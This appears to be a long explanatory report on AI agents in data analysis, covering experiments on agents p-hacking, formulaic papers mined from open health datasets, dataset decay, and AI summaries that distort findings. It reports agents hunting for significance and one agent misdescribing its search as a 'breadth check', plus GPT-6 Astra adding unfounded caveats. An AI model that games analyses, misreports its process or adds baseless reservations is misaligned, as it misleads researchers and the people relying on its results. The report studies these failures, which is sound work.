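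However, GPT-6-Luna is also the agent that reported significant findings in 97 of 99 trials with no effects. In another test, Gunsilius and colleagues gave it the immigration data and asked for the most compelling finding for a policy brief, on behalf of a team that favours more open immigration. It estimated the effect on six kinds of welfare support, all of them negative, and led with support for the unemployed because that had "the clearest negative estimate". The agent chose the strongest result, even though the team had probably hoped for a different answer.

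In its log, the agent described the extra regressions as a "breadth check" that would not affect its decisions. The team then reran the agent on subsets of the countries. It chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 subsets where that analysis gave a p-value at least as small as the original, but in only 32 of 500 where the p-value was larger. An agent's statement that it did not search for significance is therefore weak evidence that it did not.

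### Nearly 5,000 analyses of three questions

Miao's agents could choose what to measure, which left plenty of room for their beliefs to affect the results. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, removed much of that freedom by giving every agent a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, such as the difference in the probability of a red card between footballers with dark and light skin. Their other two questions were about AI assistance for programmers, and television news and political views.

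Four models from Anthropic and the Qwen family carried out 4,946 analyses under five kinds of instruction. The first described the hypothesis as implausible, the second did not mention its plausibility, and the third described it as plausible. The fourth asked the agent to look for specifications within normal practice that supported the hypothesis, and the fifth openly encouraged p-hacking. Depending on the dataset, the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the fifth instruction than under the first. Describing the hypothesis as plausible rather than implausible made a modest difference by comparison.

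An AI auditor read the full record of each run. It rejected 21% to 23% of the analyses under the first three instructions and 53% to 57% under the two that asked for support. Explicit pressure therefore produced more plainly invalid work, and a checker with access to the records could catch much of it. But the conclusions of the analyses that passed still varied with the instruction and the model.

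Agents with the same data and the same target also often disagreed about whether the hypothesis was supported. A person could therefore run an agent ten times with neutral instructions and publish only the run with the best result. The log of that run would be accurate and complete but would not show the other nine, so recording an agent's search is not enough if the person running it can discard whole runs.

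### Evidence that agents are steadier than this

Asher, Malzahn and colleagues at Stanford studied the problem in a February 2026 working paper, *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, using four published studies that had found no significant effect. This left an agent plenty of room to report a stronger result than the original. According to Miao and colleagues, ordinary instructions, and even instructions that indicated a preferred direction, shifted the estimates only modestly. The agents inflated their estimates only under explicit pressure. This is good evidence that they did not hunt for significance by default when given a definite question.

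In June, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, reached a similar conclusion about estimates but a more worrying one about interpretation. They used the immigration question and ran Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 20 times each for every set of instructions. One set was neutral, another gave the agent an anti-immigration belief, and a third told it to try several defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policies. The table shows how many runs concluded in favour of the hypothesis.

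| | Neutral | Stated belief | Told to select supporting results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Codex | 3 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The stated belief changed which methods the agents used but left their average estimates almost unchanged, and the small changes in verdicts could be due to chance. The instruction to select greatly changed Claude Code's verdicts, although its estimates as a group barely changed. The share of its estimates that were significantly negative rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, which is well within the uncertainty. The same instruction hardly changed Codex's results.

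Claude Code could reach a different verdict from similar estimates because the estimates were mixed even under neutral instructions. It produced an average of 53 per run under those instructions, and about a fifth were significantly negative. A typical run therefore had around ten results that a paper could present as its main finding in support of the hypothesis. The published estimate can change completely while the distribution of all estimates stays stable, so that stability is reassuring only if readers see all the estimates.

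Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change mainly to missing decision rules. An example of such a rule is to count the hypothesis as supported if at least four of six estimates are negative and significant. Under the instruction to select, 12 of the 20 Claude Code plans had no explicit rule, compared with 9 under neutral instructions. At least 10 of the 12 runs supported the hypothesis.

The reported counts suggest that the lack of a rule is only part of the explanation. Since 18 runs in total gave a supportive verdict, at least 6 of the 8 runs that had a rule must have done so too. Some of them had changed their rule. One run adopted a rule after seeing the results, counting how many effects pointed in the expected direction. Writing down a rule helps only if the agent does so before seeing the results, chooses a reasonable rule and sticks to it.

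### How the wording may explain the disagreement

These experiments differed in what counted as completing the task. In Asher's tests and the neutral runs of Alizadeh and colleagues, the agent had a definite question and could finish by reporting that the evidence did not support the hypothesis. Gunsilius and colleagues asked for a compelling finding, so an agent that reported nothing of interest would have failed the task. That request was enough to make the agent search for something significant, without any mention of p-hacking.

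Miao's instructions fall between the two. They included a definite question and a call for rigour, but they also required 100 specifications and a single reported result. Every agent therefore had to try many specifications and choose one result to report, and a stated belief could influence both steps. Alizadeh's agents had a similar belief and the same question, but they decided how many specifications to run and gave an overall verdict.

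Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5.5 behaved differently under identical instructions, so the wording of the instructions does not explain everything. Sonnet 5.5's behaviour also varied between tasks. When asked to select the most statistically compelling result in the minimum-wage exercise, it declined in 97.1% of runs and chose nearly the same analysis whether or not the result was favourable. In the trials with no effects, however, it reported a significant finding 74% of the time.

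One possible reason is that the minimum-wage request described p-hacking almost openly, while a request for "one compelling, defensible finding" sounds like ordinary work. Sonnet 5.5 also recognised the famous minimum-wage study in some runs, but it behaved almost identically after the team disguised the data. If the wording of the request is the reason, a test that asks agents outright to p-hack will overestimate their resistance to the less explicit requests that researchers actually make.

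### Looking for signs in 651 finished papers

The teams in these experiments could see the selection because they had the logs or knew the true answer. Most readers have only the papers. Cunningham (2026), an economist outside the project, examined 651 of the APE papers, using Claude Code to extract them and OpenAI's models to analyze them along many dimensions. He asks in his post's title whether the agents p-hack, but his main goal, according to Digital Humanities Now, was to learn what the papers reveal about how AI agents expect people to present policy research.

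A common way to detect p-hacking in a large group of papers is to look for a pile-up of p-values just below 0.05. If analysts keep adjusting a specification until the p-value falls below 0.05, many results will end up just under that threshold. Gunsilius and colleagues found such a pile-up when they reran GPT-6-Luna on the minimum-wage data, and traced most of it to changes in the specification, including the measure of employment.

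The absence of a pile-up of p-values just below the significance threshold is only weak evidence that researchers did not p-hack. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, simulated two groups of researchers who kept trying analyses until one was significant. One group made small changes, so each p-value was closely related to the last (a correlation of 0.75). The other switched between unrelated tests. Both groups raised their false-positive rate from 5% to about 30%, but only the first produced a pile-up. With unrelated tests, the p-value moves by an average of 33 percentage points between attempts, so the first significant result is not especially likely to fall just below the threshold.

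Agents can make this test even weaker because they can run hundreds of analyses and choose the best. When no effect exists, the smallest of 300 independent p-values averages about 0.003, far below where a reader would look for a pile-up. A smooth distribution in the APE papers would therefore not rule out this kind of selection. A pile-up would be informative, since there is no good innocent reason for results to gather just below an arbitrary threshold. Journals that prefer significant results can also produce one, but that explanation would not apply to APE because it publishes its failures.

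### An agent told to find something worth reporting

An agent that starts when the nurses' team posts its survey has no client and no hypothesis, so its standing instructions have to supply both. If they tell it to find something worth reporting, they resemble the request that produced significant findings in 54% to 98% of the trials with no effects. At those rates, a hundred datasets with no real effects would yield between 54 and 98 significant findings, instead of the five or so expected by chance.

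Real datasets usually contain some real effects, and a search for significant results tends to find these too. Gunsilius and colleagues gave GPT-6-Luna simulated trials in which the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, with knock-on effects on hours, earnings and training. The agent reported a significant finding in all 99 usable trials, but in 12 of them its main finding concerned an outcome that the programme had not affected. When the effect on employment was 9.6 points, the agent made this error only once. The risk is therefore greatest where the data are small or noisy, or contain few or weak real effects. Readers cannot use the p-value to spot these errors, because all 198 main findings were significant.

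Automation also removes some protections. A person who requests an analysis might read in Claude's write-up that the finding fails a statistical correction and decide not to publish, but a pipeline that releases everything it produces skips that review. The pipeline also applies the same instructions to every dataset, so one badly chosen phrase can bias an entire collection of papers in the same direction.

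The instructions could instead name a comparison before the agent opens the answers. For the nurses, that might be average sleep on rotating and fixed shifts, among all respondents, with a set list of adjustments. The instructions could also state that "no clear difference" is a complete and acceptable result. If the agent has to choose its own question, it could do so from the codebook alone, as long as the codebook does not summarise the answers. But it would then miss patterns that nobody thought to look for, and finding those is the main reason to let an agent explore. If the pipeline allows exploration, it should publish the result as a lead to test on other nurses, without a p-value that suggests it has already been tested.

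## What happens when thousands of papers draw on the same open dataset?

The agents in those experiments ran many analyses and reported one. A research field can produce the same kind of false finding even if each team runs only one test, because journals prefer positive results and nobody counts the tests behind them. The best-documented case is NHANES, the US health survey. It combines interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests, aims to recruit about 10,000 new people every two years, and puts the data online for anyone to download. The 2021–2023 round has more than 700 variables, which makes about 245,000 possible pairs. Mainous (2025), in *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science*, points out that a group can correlate these variables with one another until a result is significant, without stating a hypothesis.

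### One template, 341 papers

In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) searched for NHANES papers that link a single factor, such as a vitamin level, to a single health condition. Many of these papers are formulaic, made from a template that changes little except the variables. The search found 341 papers in 147 journals, all reporting a significant association. About four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023, and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October.

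The rise began before ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. Free software packages already let researchers download NHANES data and analyse it in a standard way, so language models probably made a quick process faster.

Depression was the most popular condition, with 28 papers linking it to blood cadmium, dental health, vitamin C and much else. None of the papers corrected for multiple testing across the set. Suchak and colleagues did so afterwards, using the Benjamini–Yekutieli method, which limits the expected share of false results among the findings that stay significant. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies each by the number of tests and by a factor that allows for related tests (3.93 for 28 tests), and divides by the rank. One paper had linked muscle mass to depression with a p-value of 0.008, which ties for ranks 14 and 15. The method uses the higher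 rank, so the corrected value is

0.008 × 28 × 3.93 / 15 ≈ 0.059.

After correction, only 13 of the 28 findings were still significant. The other 15 may include real effects, but the evidence for them is weaker than reported. The correction is also lenient in one way, because it counts only published, significant results. Nobody knows how many other factors researchers tested against depression and dropped.

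Suchak and colleagues also found that many papers used only some of the available years. They checked 14 papers on an inflammation index calculated from blood cell counts, and ten of them used part of the data without explaining why. Two of the 14 linked the index to diabetes. One used data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although NHANES had suitable data from 1999 to 2020. An author may have a good reason to leave out years, for example if the survey collected an important adjustment variable only in certain years. But a reader can't tell that author's paper from one by someone who tried several ranges and kept the one with the best result.

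Some papers repeat each other almost exactly. In *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* (2025), Maupin, Suchak and colleagues looked for NHANES papers that tested the same factor against the same condition in the same national population. They found 411 papers covering 156 pairs of factor and condition. Twelve of the papers appeared in 2022 and 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers roughly doubled. Six papers in one year linked the oxidative balance score, a measure of diet and lifestyle, to chronic kidney disease.

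### A surge in nine datasets

*Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this was happening elsewhere by counting the papers that named each of 36 health and biomedical datasets in the title or abstract. The researchers fitted a forecasting model to the yearly counts from 2014 to 2022, when language models had little influence, and projected the trend to 2025. Five datasets had too few papers or too short a history to model. For nine of the other 31, the 2025 count was above the forecast's 95% interval.

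Together, the nine datasets accounted for 23,005 papers in 2025, three times as many as in 2022. The forecast was about 11,400, which leaves an estimated excess of 11,577 papers, or half the year's output. As a control, Spick and colleagues counted papers on genomics, a field that adopted much stricter statistical thresholds and reporting standards after publishing many unreliable findings years ago. Genomics papers increased only 1.4-fold, so general growth in publishing explains little of the surge.

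The titles also became more alike. The table shows the word or name whose use in titles rose most for each dataset.

| Dataset | Contents | Growth in papers, 2022–2025 | Share of titles with the word, 2022 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDC WONDER | US deaths and other public-health records | 17.4-fold | "trends": 20%, 69% |
| TriNetX | Patient records from hospitals | 8.0-fold | "TriNetX": 4%, 22% |
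| FAERS | Reports of suspected drug side effects | 5.6-fold | "FAERS": 26%, 55% |
| FinnGen | Genes and health records in Finland | 5.5-fold | "causal": 17%, 31% |
| Global Burden of Disease | Estimates of illness and death worldwide | 3.2-fold | "analysis": 21%, 42% |
| CHARLS | Survey of older people in China | 2.9-fold | "CHARLS": 9%, 29% |
| NHANES | US health survey | 2.4-fold | "NHANES": 22%, 43% |
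| UK Biobank | Genes and health of British volunteers | 2.3-fold | "risk": 29%, 33% |
| MIMIC | Intensive-care records | 2.3-fold | "MIMIC-IV": 8%, 29% |

In genomics, no word's share changed by more than 2.5 percentage points. The evidence for templates is therefore strong for CDC WONDER and weak for UK Biobank, where the largest change was four points. UK Biobank has also released new kinds of data over the years, which is a legitimate reason for more papers.

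The excess of 11,577 is an estimate of how many papers are above the trend, and some of them may be good. Spick and colleagues did not read and judge each one. Their forecast also rests on only nine yearly counts. And because they searched titles and abstracts, their counts would rise if authors started naming their dataset there more often, which the table suggests many did. That could explain some of the growth, but is very unlikely to explain a 17-fold increase. A separate group found similar growth for FAERS. According to Retraction Watch's *Journal bans drug safety database papers as they flood the literature* (2025), the group's count of studies rose from about 100 in 2021 to 600 in 2024.

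It is much harder to establish who or what wrote the papers. Spick and colleagues suspect paper mills, businesses that mass-produce manuscripts and sell them to academics who need publications. But they acknowledge that, from outside, a paper mill's output looks the same as that of many individuals using language models on their own. The growth in TriNetX papers came mostly from the United States, often from medical schools, so the demand is not confined to countries with well-known paper mills. Signs of AI in the text don't settle the question either. *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象* (王, 2026) reports on a study that estimated language-model use in 77% of the 2025 papers in a large biomedical archive, but detectors cannot distinguish a paper that a model wrote from one in which it only corrected the English.

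As far as these studies show, people initiated all of these papers. The papers are evidence of what happens when analysis becomes easier, but they don't show that any analysis started because a dataset appeared. The studies also leave out manuscripts that journals rejected. The publisher Frontiers alone rejected more than 12,000 simple analyses of public data in a year, over 3,000 of them on NHANES, according to 康 (2026), in *AI生成「無意義研究」湧入醫學期刊 審稿挑戰嚴峻*.

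Byrne and Stender (2025), in *More science friction for less science fiction*, describe the NHANES papers as one in a series of such waves. Earlier waves included meta-analyses of one or two genes. They expect authors and paper mills to move on after exhausting a dataset. Spick and colleagues see the surge reaching different datasets at different times, but so far they see no obvious sign that anyone is abandoning the earlier ones.

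### A thousand pairs, 65 findings

Suppose researchers test 1,000 pairs of an exposure and a disease, and only 20 of the pairs are really related. Each test uses the 5% threshold and has 80% power, meaning that it detects a real effect 80% of the time. On average, the results would be:

| | Significant | Not significant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real relationship | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| No relationship | 49 | 931 | 980 |
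| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Of the 65 significant findings, 49 (about 75%) are false. Each test had a 5% false-positive rate, but that rate applies to the 980 pairs with no relationship, and readers mostly see the 65 significant results.

A single team that tested all 1,000 pairs would know to correct for the number of tests. If 1,000 teams test one pair each, no team sees a need to correct, because each has only one p-value from one properly run test. Most of the 935 teams without a significant result will probably not write a paper, and the other 65 teams will publish theirs.

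The result depends heavily on how researchers choose the pairs. If 200 of the 1,000 pairs were real, 160 findings would be true and 40 false, so only 20% would be false. Increasing statistical power helps much less. With 20 real pairs and perfect power, 71% of the findings would still be false. Findings are therefore much more likely to be true when a researcher starts with a good biological reason to expect a relationship than when they work through a list of variables.

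Correcting for multiple tests also makes real effects harder to detect. The Bonferroni threshold for 1,000 tests is 0.00005, which would reduce the expected number of false findings from 49 to about 0.05. But if each real effect is just large enough for 80% power at the usual threshold, the expected number of true findings would fall from 16 to about two, and recovering the others would take more data.

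The 49 false findings come from chance alone. An association that is real in the data can also mislead if something else causes both the exposure and the disease. Maupin and colleagues found three NHANES papers that link low vitamin D to depression. In a more careful analysis of the same survey, the link disappeared after adjusting for diet quality and whether people could afford enough food. No correction for multiple testing would have revealed this. The three simpler papers had 30 citations in total, and the more careful one had two.

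### Dataset decay

In *Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets*, Thompson, Wright and colleagues (2020) considered how researchers could correct for one another's tests. The more tests people have already run on a dataset, the stricter the threshold for the next one has to be, so the dataset gradually loses its ability to support new findings. They call this *dataset decay*, although the records themselves don't change and only the evidence a new p-value can provide declines.

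Their basic example has two p-values, 0.001 and 0.04, which could come from testing whether shifts affect the nurses' sleep and back pain, respectively. A team that runs both tests and applies a Bonferroni correction uses a threshold of 0.025, so it reports an effect on sleep only. But if two teams split the same two tests, with the first testing sleep and posting the data and the second then using the same data to test back pain, each uses a threshold of 0.05 and reports an effect.

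Thompson and colleagues argue that neither the delay nor the change of team can justify the extra finding. Otherwise, researchers could avoid correcting by waiting a week between tests or by handing the tests out to friends. It is harder to decide which tests belong together. Statisticians correct within a *family* of tests that bear on the same question, but they have argued for decades about where a family ends. It would be strange to penalise a study of hearing loss because someone else once used NHANES to study asthma. Thompson and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb that if one researcher running a group of tests together would have to correct for them, different researchers running them at different times should too. Under that rule, the 28 depression papers could reasonably be treated as one family, but all NHANES papers together probably could not.

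They compared three ways to set the threshold for each new test:

| Method | Rule | Threshold for the tenth test | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-debt | Divide 0.05 by the number of tests so far, including the new one | 0.005 | The total risk of a false positive keeps growing, though slowly |
| Alpha-spending | Start with a budget of 0.05 and spend half of what remains on each test | 0.00005 | The depositors must accept a stricter threshold for their own first test |
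| Alpha-investing | Spend from a budget that grows after a significant result and shrinks after others | Depends on earlier results | Someone must record every test and its result in order |

None of these methods gives depositors a reason to share, keeps the data fully open and holds the false-positive rate steady all at once. With alpha-spending, each careless test uses up part of a shared allowance for false positives, so researchers would have a reason to keep others away from the data. Alpha-debt is the easiest on depositors, because later tests never change the significance threshold for their own tests. Over 100 tests of effects that don't exist, it would allow about 0.26 false positives on average, compared with five if nobody corrected for multiple testing.

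Thompson and colleagues then tried the methods on real brain scans from the Human Connectome Project. They tested whether the thickness of 68 brain regions was related to each of 182 measures of behaviour and other traits, 12,376 tests in all. Correcting for all the tests together left two significant findings. When they instead treated each measure as a separate paper that corrected only for its own 68 tests, they got 30 or 44, depending on the correction. Alpha-debt gave about three on average when they put the papers in random order. Alpha-spending and alpha-investing each averaged less than one, so they would usually have missed even the two findings from the full correction. The true relationships are unknown, so some of the extra 28 or 42 findings may be real, but readers of 182 separate papers would have no way to tell which.

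All three methods require a count of earlier tests, and nobody has that count for an open dataset. Researchers leave many failed tests unpublished, and anyone can download the files without reporting what they did. AI agents make keeping count even less realistic. One of the agents in Gunsilius's trials typically ran 312 tests to produce one finding. If it had reported them all, alpha-debt would have set the threshold for the next researcher at 0.05/313, or about 0.00016.

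Thompson and colleagues therefore propose other remedies. A repository could describe a dataset before releasing it and give researchers time to preregister their tests. It could keep a list of known uses, so that later users can at least estimate how many tests came before theirs. It could also hold back part of the data and let researchers check a finding against it once they have settled on an analysis. This works less well for small datasets, where the held-back part may be too small to confirm a finding. The most radical proposal is to treat every analysis of open data as exploratory, a source of hypotheses to be tested on new data.

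NHANES suits that last approach because each round recruits new people. A researcher could find a pattern in the rounds up to 2018 and test it once in a later one. A pattern that arose by chance would have only a 5% chance of being significant again. But this protection also weakens if hundreds of people search all the rounds at once.

There is less direct evidence of dataset decay than the argument for it might suggest. *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* found that 43 of 95 papers on detecting schizophrenia from brain waves used the same open dataset. It raises dataset decay as a possible reason for some of the impressive results, but notes that its data do not show this. In machine learning, where thousands of teams compete on the same test data, *OpenML*, a review of a platform for sharing such datasets, reports no known documented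 case in which reuse made models fit one dataset's quirks. This is somewhat reassuring for machine learning, where competitors usually try to improve one score on one task. But NHANES papers each report a different relationship, and their authors can choose which one to report after seeing the data.

### Six copies in one review

Doctors rarely read all the papers on a question. They rely on systematic reviews, which collect the relevant studies and often combine their estimates in a meta-analysis. Combining makes sense when the studies are independent, because chance errors in different samples tend to cancel out, but six papers on the same people share the same chance errors, so combining them doesn't have this benefit.

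Suppose six papers analyse identical data and each gets a p-value of 0.04. A meta-analysis that treats them as six separate samples would divide the standard error by the square root of six and get a combined p-value below one in a million, although the evidence is still one result with a p-value of 0.04. Real papers usually overlap only partly because they choose slightly different years and ages, which also makes the overlap harder to notice. Rudan, Song and colleagues (2025) raise a related problem with the Global Burden of Disease study in *Journal of Global Health’s Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories*. Some papers republish extracts from the study's supplementary files, and it is unclear how much of their content is new.

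In *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews* (2025), Tang and Cai checked the references of 200,000 systematic reviews in the life sciences against a list of papers that journals had retracted because they came from paper mills. They found 299 reviews (0.15%) that used at least one such paper as evidence. The yearly number of such reviews rose from one in 2015 to 105 in 2023, then fell to 65 in 2024, perhaps because journals had not yet retracted the newest papers. About a third of the citations came after the cited paper had been retracted. A US federal rule of January 2023, which added uterine cancer to the illnesses linked to the World Trade Center attacks, cited one of the most heavily affected reviews.

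Tang and Cai did not examine whether the retracted papers changed the reviews' conclusions. Their 0.15% figure is also a poor guide to how many reviews contain formulaic papers, because such papers usually use real data and journals seldom retract them. Charles Khouri, a pharmacologist at Grenoble Alpes University Hospital who studies the FAERS papers, told Retraction Watch that they are hard to retract "because there is no fraud". By September 2025, journals had retracted only two of them.

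Reviewers therefore have to assess these papers themselves. The GRADE Working Group's *Do you Know Where Your Data are Coming From?* (2026) advises them to watch for formulaic titles, implausible effects, and a lack of preregistration or correction for multiple testing. These signs warrant a closer look but are a poor basis for automatic exclusion. Excluding every paper with a formulaic title would also have removed the 13 depression findings, out of 28, that remained significant after correction.

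### False alarms about drugs

FAERS, the US Food and Drug Administration's collection of side-effect reports, held 31.8 million records in 2025. Doctors, patients and others submit the reports voluntarily. Researchers search FAERS with *disproportionality analysis*, which compares how often reports on different drugs mention the same problem. If 2% of the reports on one drug mention kidney injury, compared with 1% of the reports on other drugs, the ratio is 2, and a researcher may call this a signal.

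FAERS contains no count of the people who took each drug, so the ratio doesn't measure how likely a patient is to suffer kidney injury. The ratio can also change when the drug's effects stay the same. If a television programme about kidney injury led more patients to report it, the ratio might rise from 2 to 3. The illness that a drug treats can look like a side effect. Khouri pointed to a paper that linked sildenafil to pulmonary hypertension, which doctors prescribe it to treat.

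*Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (Hammad, Naylor and colleagues, 2025) describes two signals that later research did not support. One linked statins, which lower cholesterol, to the nerve disease ALS. The other linked SGLT2 inhibitors, a group of diabetes drugs, to sudden kidney injury, but later studies suggested that these drugs may protect the kidneys. Hammad and colleagues work for the drug company Takeda, which has an interest in avoiding alarms, but the FDA's investigation also found no increased risk of ALS from statins.

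Other signals are real and important. A disproportionality analysis suggested that the diabetes drug pioglitazone might raise the risk of bladder cancer. Further studies supported this, and the drug's label changed. Khouri estimates that 60 to 70% of label changes after a drug's approval begin with databases of this kind. A true warning may go unnoticed among hundreds of similar papers, and a false alarm may lead patients to stop taking a useful drug. Khouri and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Rising Misuse of Pharmacovigilance Reporting Systems* that such papers can raise unfounded alarm among doctors and patients, and they offer criteria for recognising robust signals.

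More papers on FAERS cannot correct a bias in how people report to it. *Pharmacoepidemiology in chronic diseases*, an editorial on a collection of drug studies, notes that all nine of the collection's side-effect analyses used FAERS and only one also used a Japanese database. It recommends checking signals in other countries' systems, where publicity and reporting habits differ. That would help identify some false alarms, but it may miss those caused by patients' illnesses, since a drug's typical patients are often ill in the same ways everywhere.

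### What the next models learn

Language models learn from published papers, so false findings may also affect later AI systems. Charlie Harrison, who worked on both the Suchak and Spick studies, says in Aberystwyth University's *AI fuels surge in questionable health research, study warns* (2025) that flawed papers will train the next generation of models, "so the problem is baked in". Neither study tested this. Developers could limit the effect by filtering the training data, and a model might learn to discount papers that follow a template.

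An agent that searches the literature before choosing a question can be misled by false findings even if it wasn't trained on them. If it looked up vitamin D and depression in NHANES, it would find three papers reporting a link and one explaining the link away, and the three would have most of the citations. To give the right answer, it would have to notice that all four used the same survey and that only one adjusted for whether people could afford enough food.

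## Can an instant summary of new data be trusted?

Most people will encounter an automatic analysis as a short summary, which can mislead even when the analysis is correct. The risk depends largely on whether the AI system is summarising a paper or a dataset. Researchers usually state in a paper whom they studied, how sure they are and what their data cannot show. The system can copy those limits, and a reader can compare the summary with the paper. If the nurses' team posts its answers before writing anything, the system has only the columns and the codebook, and has to work out what they support.

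### Four kinds of error

Suppose the correct finding is that, among the 2,000 nurses who answered, those on rotating shifts slept 24 minutes less on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 18 to 30 minutes. A summary could get this wrong in several ways:

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong number | "Nurses on rotating shifts slept 42 minutes less." |
| Claim broader than the sample | "Shift workers sleep less." |
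| Causal wording for a correlation | "Rotating shifts cost nurses 24 minutes of sleep." |
| Lost uncertainty | "The difference is 24 minutes," with no range |

When a model summarizes papers, wrong numbers often come from misreading the papers. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, a GPT model's drafts of a lymphoma guideline contained 62 errors, including wrong study data in 15 places and 12 invented studies. A Gemini model made 36 errors. Models invent less on simpler tasks. For *SciZoom* (2026), two people checked 223 statements that models had written about the contributions of 50 papers, and found 91.7% fully supported and none wholly unsupported. When a model summarizes raw data, a wrong number is more likely to come from its code, which may read a placeholder as a real value or ignore a survey weight.

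The other errors make a claim stronger than the evidence. The grading scheme in *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) separates overstatements, such as turning a reported correlation into a cause, from unsupported additions, such as giving a reason that appears nowhere in the source. Explanations of raw data are especially prone to unsupported additions. The nurses' file, for example, has columns for shifts and hours of sleep but none for why the two are related.

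Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, gave three language models records of college students' activity, sleep and mood, and asked them to explain days that were unusual for a particular student. In the 14,922 explanations collected, the models often described the change correctly but attributed it to stress, fatigue or social withdrawal without enough support in the data. Giving them more data did not reliably help. Telling them to stay within the evidence reduced the problem but did not remove it. All three models were small and much weaker than current agents, so the study identifies a kind of error to look for but doesn't establish how common it is now.

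A summary can also leave out uncertainty when the result is negative. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* reports that GPT-5 sometimes confused "no benefit" with "no evidence". If only 40 of the nurses had back pain, a comparison between shifts would probably not be statistically significant, but that would not show that shifts make no difference to back pain.

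### How often models broaden a claim

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, had ten models write 4,900 summaries in total, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full medical articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it applied a result to a whole category of people or things, put it in the present tense, or recommended an action. For example, one abstract concluded that two doses of the drug dulaglutide improved blood-sugar control over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. In its summary, LLaMA 3.3 described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them.

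Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries did.

| Model | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Peters and Chin-Yee report overgeneralisation rates of 26% to 73% for the first three models, after subtracting the 20 abstracts. Asking for accuracy raised these rates, except for LLaMA's, which was already so high that it had little room to rise. They recommend Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries had twice as many broad conclusions as the abstracts (p = 0.064), so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that it kept to the original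 scope.

For the full articles, the two researchers also compared the models' summaries with ones that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Experts writing for other experts are a demanding comparison, and a university press office might have done worse. The test also counts a change from "slept" to "sleep" as broader even if the broader claim is true, because it compares the summary with the original and does not check whether the evidence supports either.

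*Generics in science communication* suggests a possible reason for the models' habit. Models rated scientific conclusions, including sweeping ones, more favourably than laypeople or experts did.

### Newer models err in both directions

The ten models are now out of date. Tests from 2026 show that the problem remains, but they cannot show whether it has shrunk, because they use different texts and scoring.

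Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked models to rewrite single scientific findings as news. GPT-5.4 changed how certain the finding sounded in 46% of cases, Claude Opus 4.7 in 56% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 70%. Claude and Gemini more often made findings sound more certain, while GPT-5.4 more often did the opposite. Human journalists had changed the certainty of the same findings in about 24% of cases, although they may have had more context and different aims. Belem and colleagues then told a group of mostly smaller models to preserve the original certainty. Roughly 40% of the rewrites still changed it, though increases and decreases became about equally common.

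Long reports that combine many sources have a similar problem, called smoothing in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026). For each main claim in a report, one agent searched the cited documents for support and another searched for evidence that limited or contradicted the claim. A judge model then scored how far the claim went beyond that evidence. Across four sets of questions, 23% to 32% of claims from two versions of GPT-5.6 had at least material smoothing, compared with 45% to 54% from Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% from Gemini Deep Research. One of the GPT-5.6 versions, Luna, had opened only 19% of the pages it cited. Despite its relatively good result in 2025, Claude is evidently not the safest choice for every kind of summary.

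The newest GPT models can also be too cautious. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had twelve models write paragraphs from sheets that listed a study's method and results but left out the authors' interpretation, a task close to summarising a new dataset. GPT-6 Astra added at least one reservation with no basis in the sheet to every discussion paragraph, far more than the other models.

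Some of this caution is useful. In a second task, GPT-6 Astra revised paragraphs from published papers to address a reviewer's likely concerns, and two PhD students compared its changes with the full papers. Both students identified 18 changes as retractions of an author's claim. They agreed that 13 of these were justified and one was unnecessary. The reservations that models added were less useful. The students checked 60 of these from three models, and both judged 36 redundant, 16 justified and 3 wrong.

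AI reviewers nevertheless lowered the overall score by an average of 0.82 points on a ten-point scale when Liao and colleagues removed the caveats. Four human readers found GPT-6 Astra's cautious versions harder to read. A pipeline that revises its drafts for simulated referees, as Project APE does, may therefore add caveats that don't help readers.

The direction of the error in an AI summary depends on the model and the request, so a reader cannot correct for it by discounting every summary a little. Models added almost no reservations when asked to polish a paragraph, but the same models added many when asked to check its claims.

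### The Data Journalist Agent

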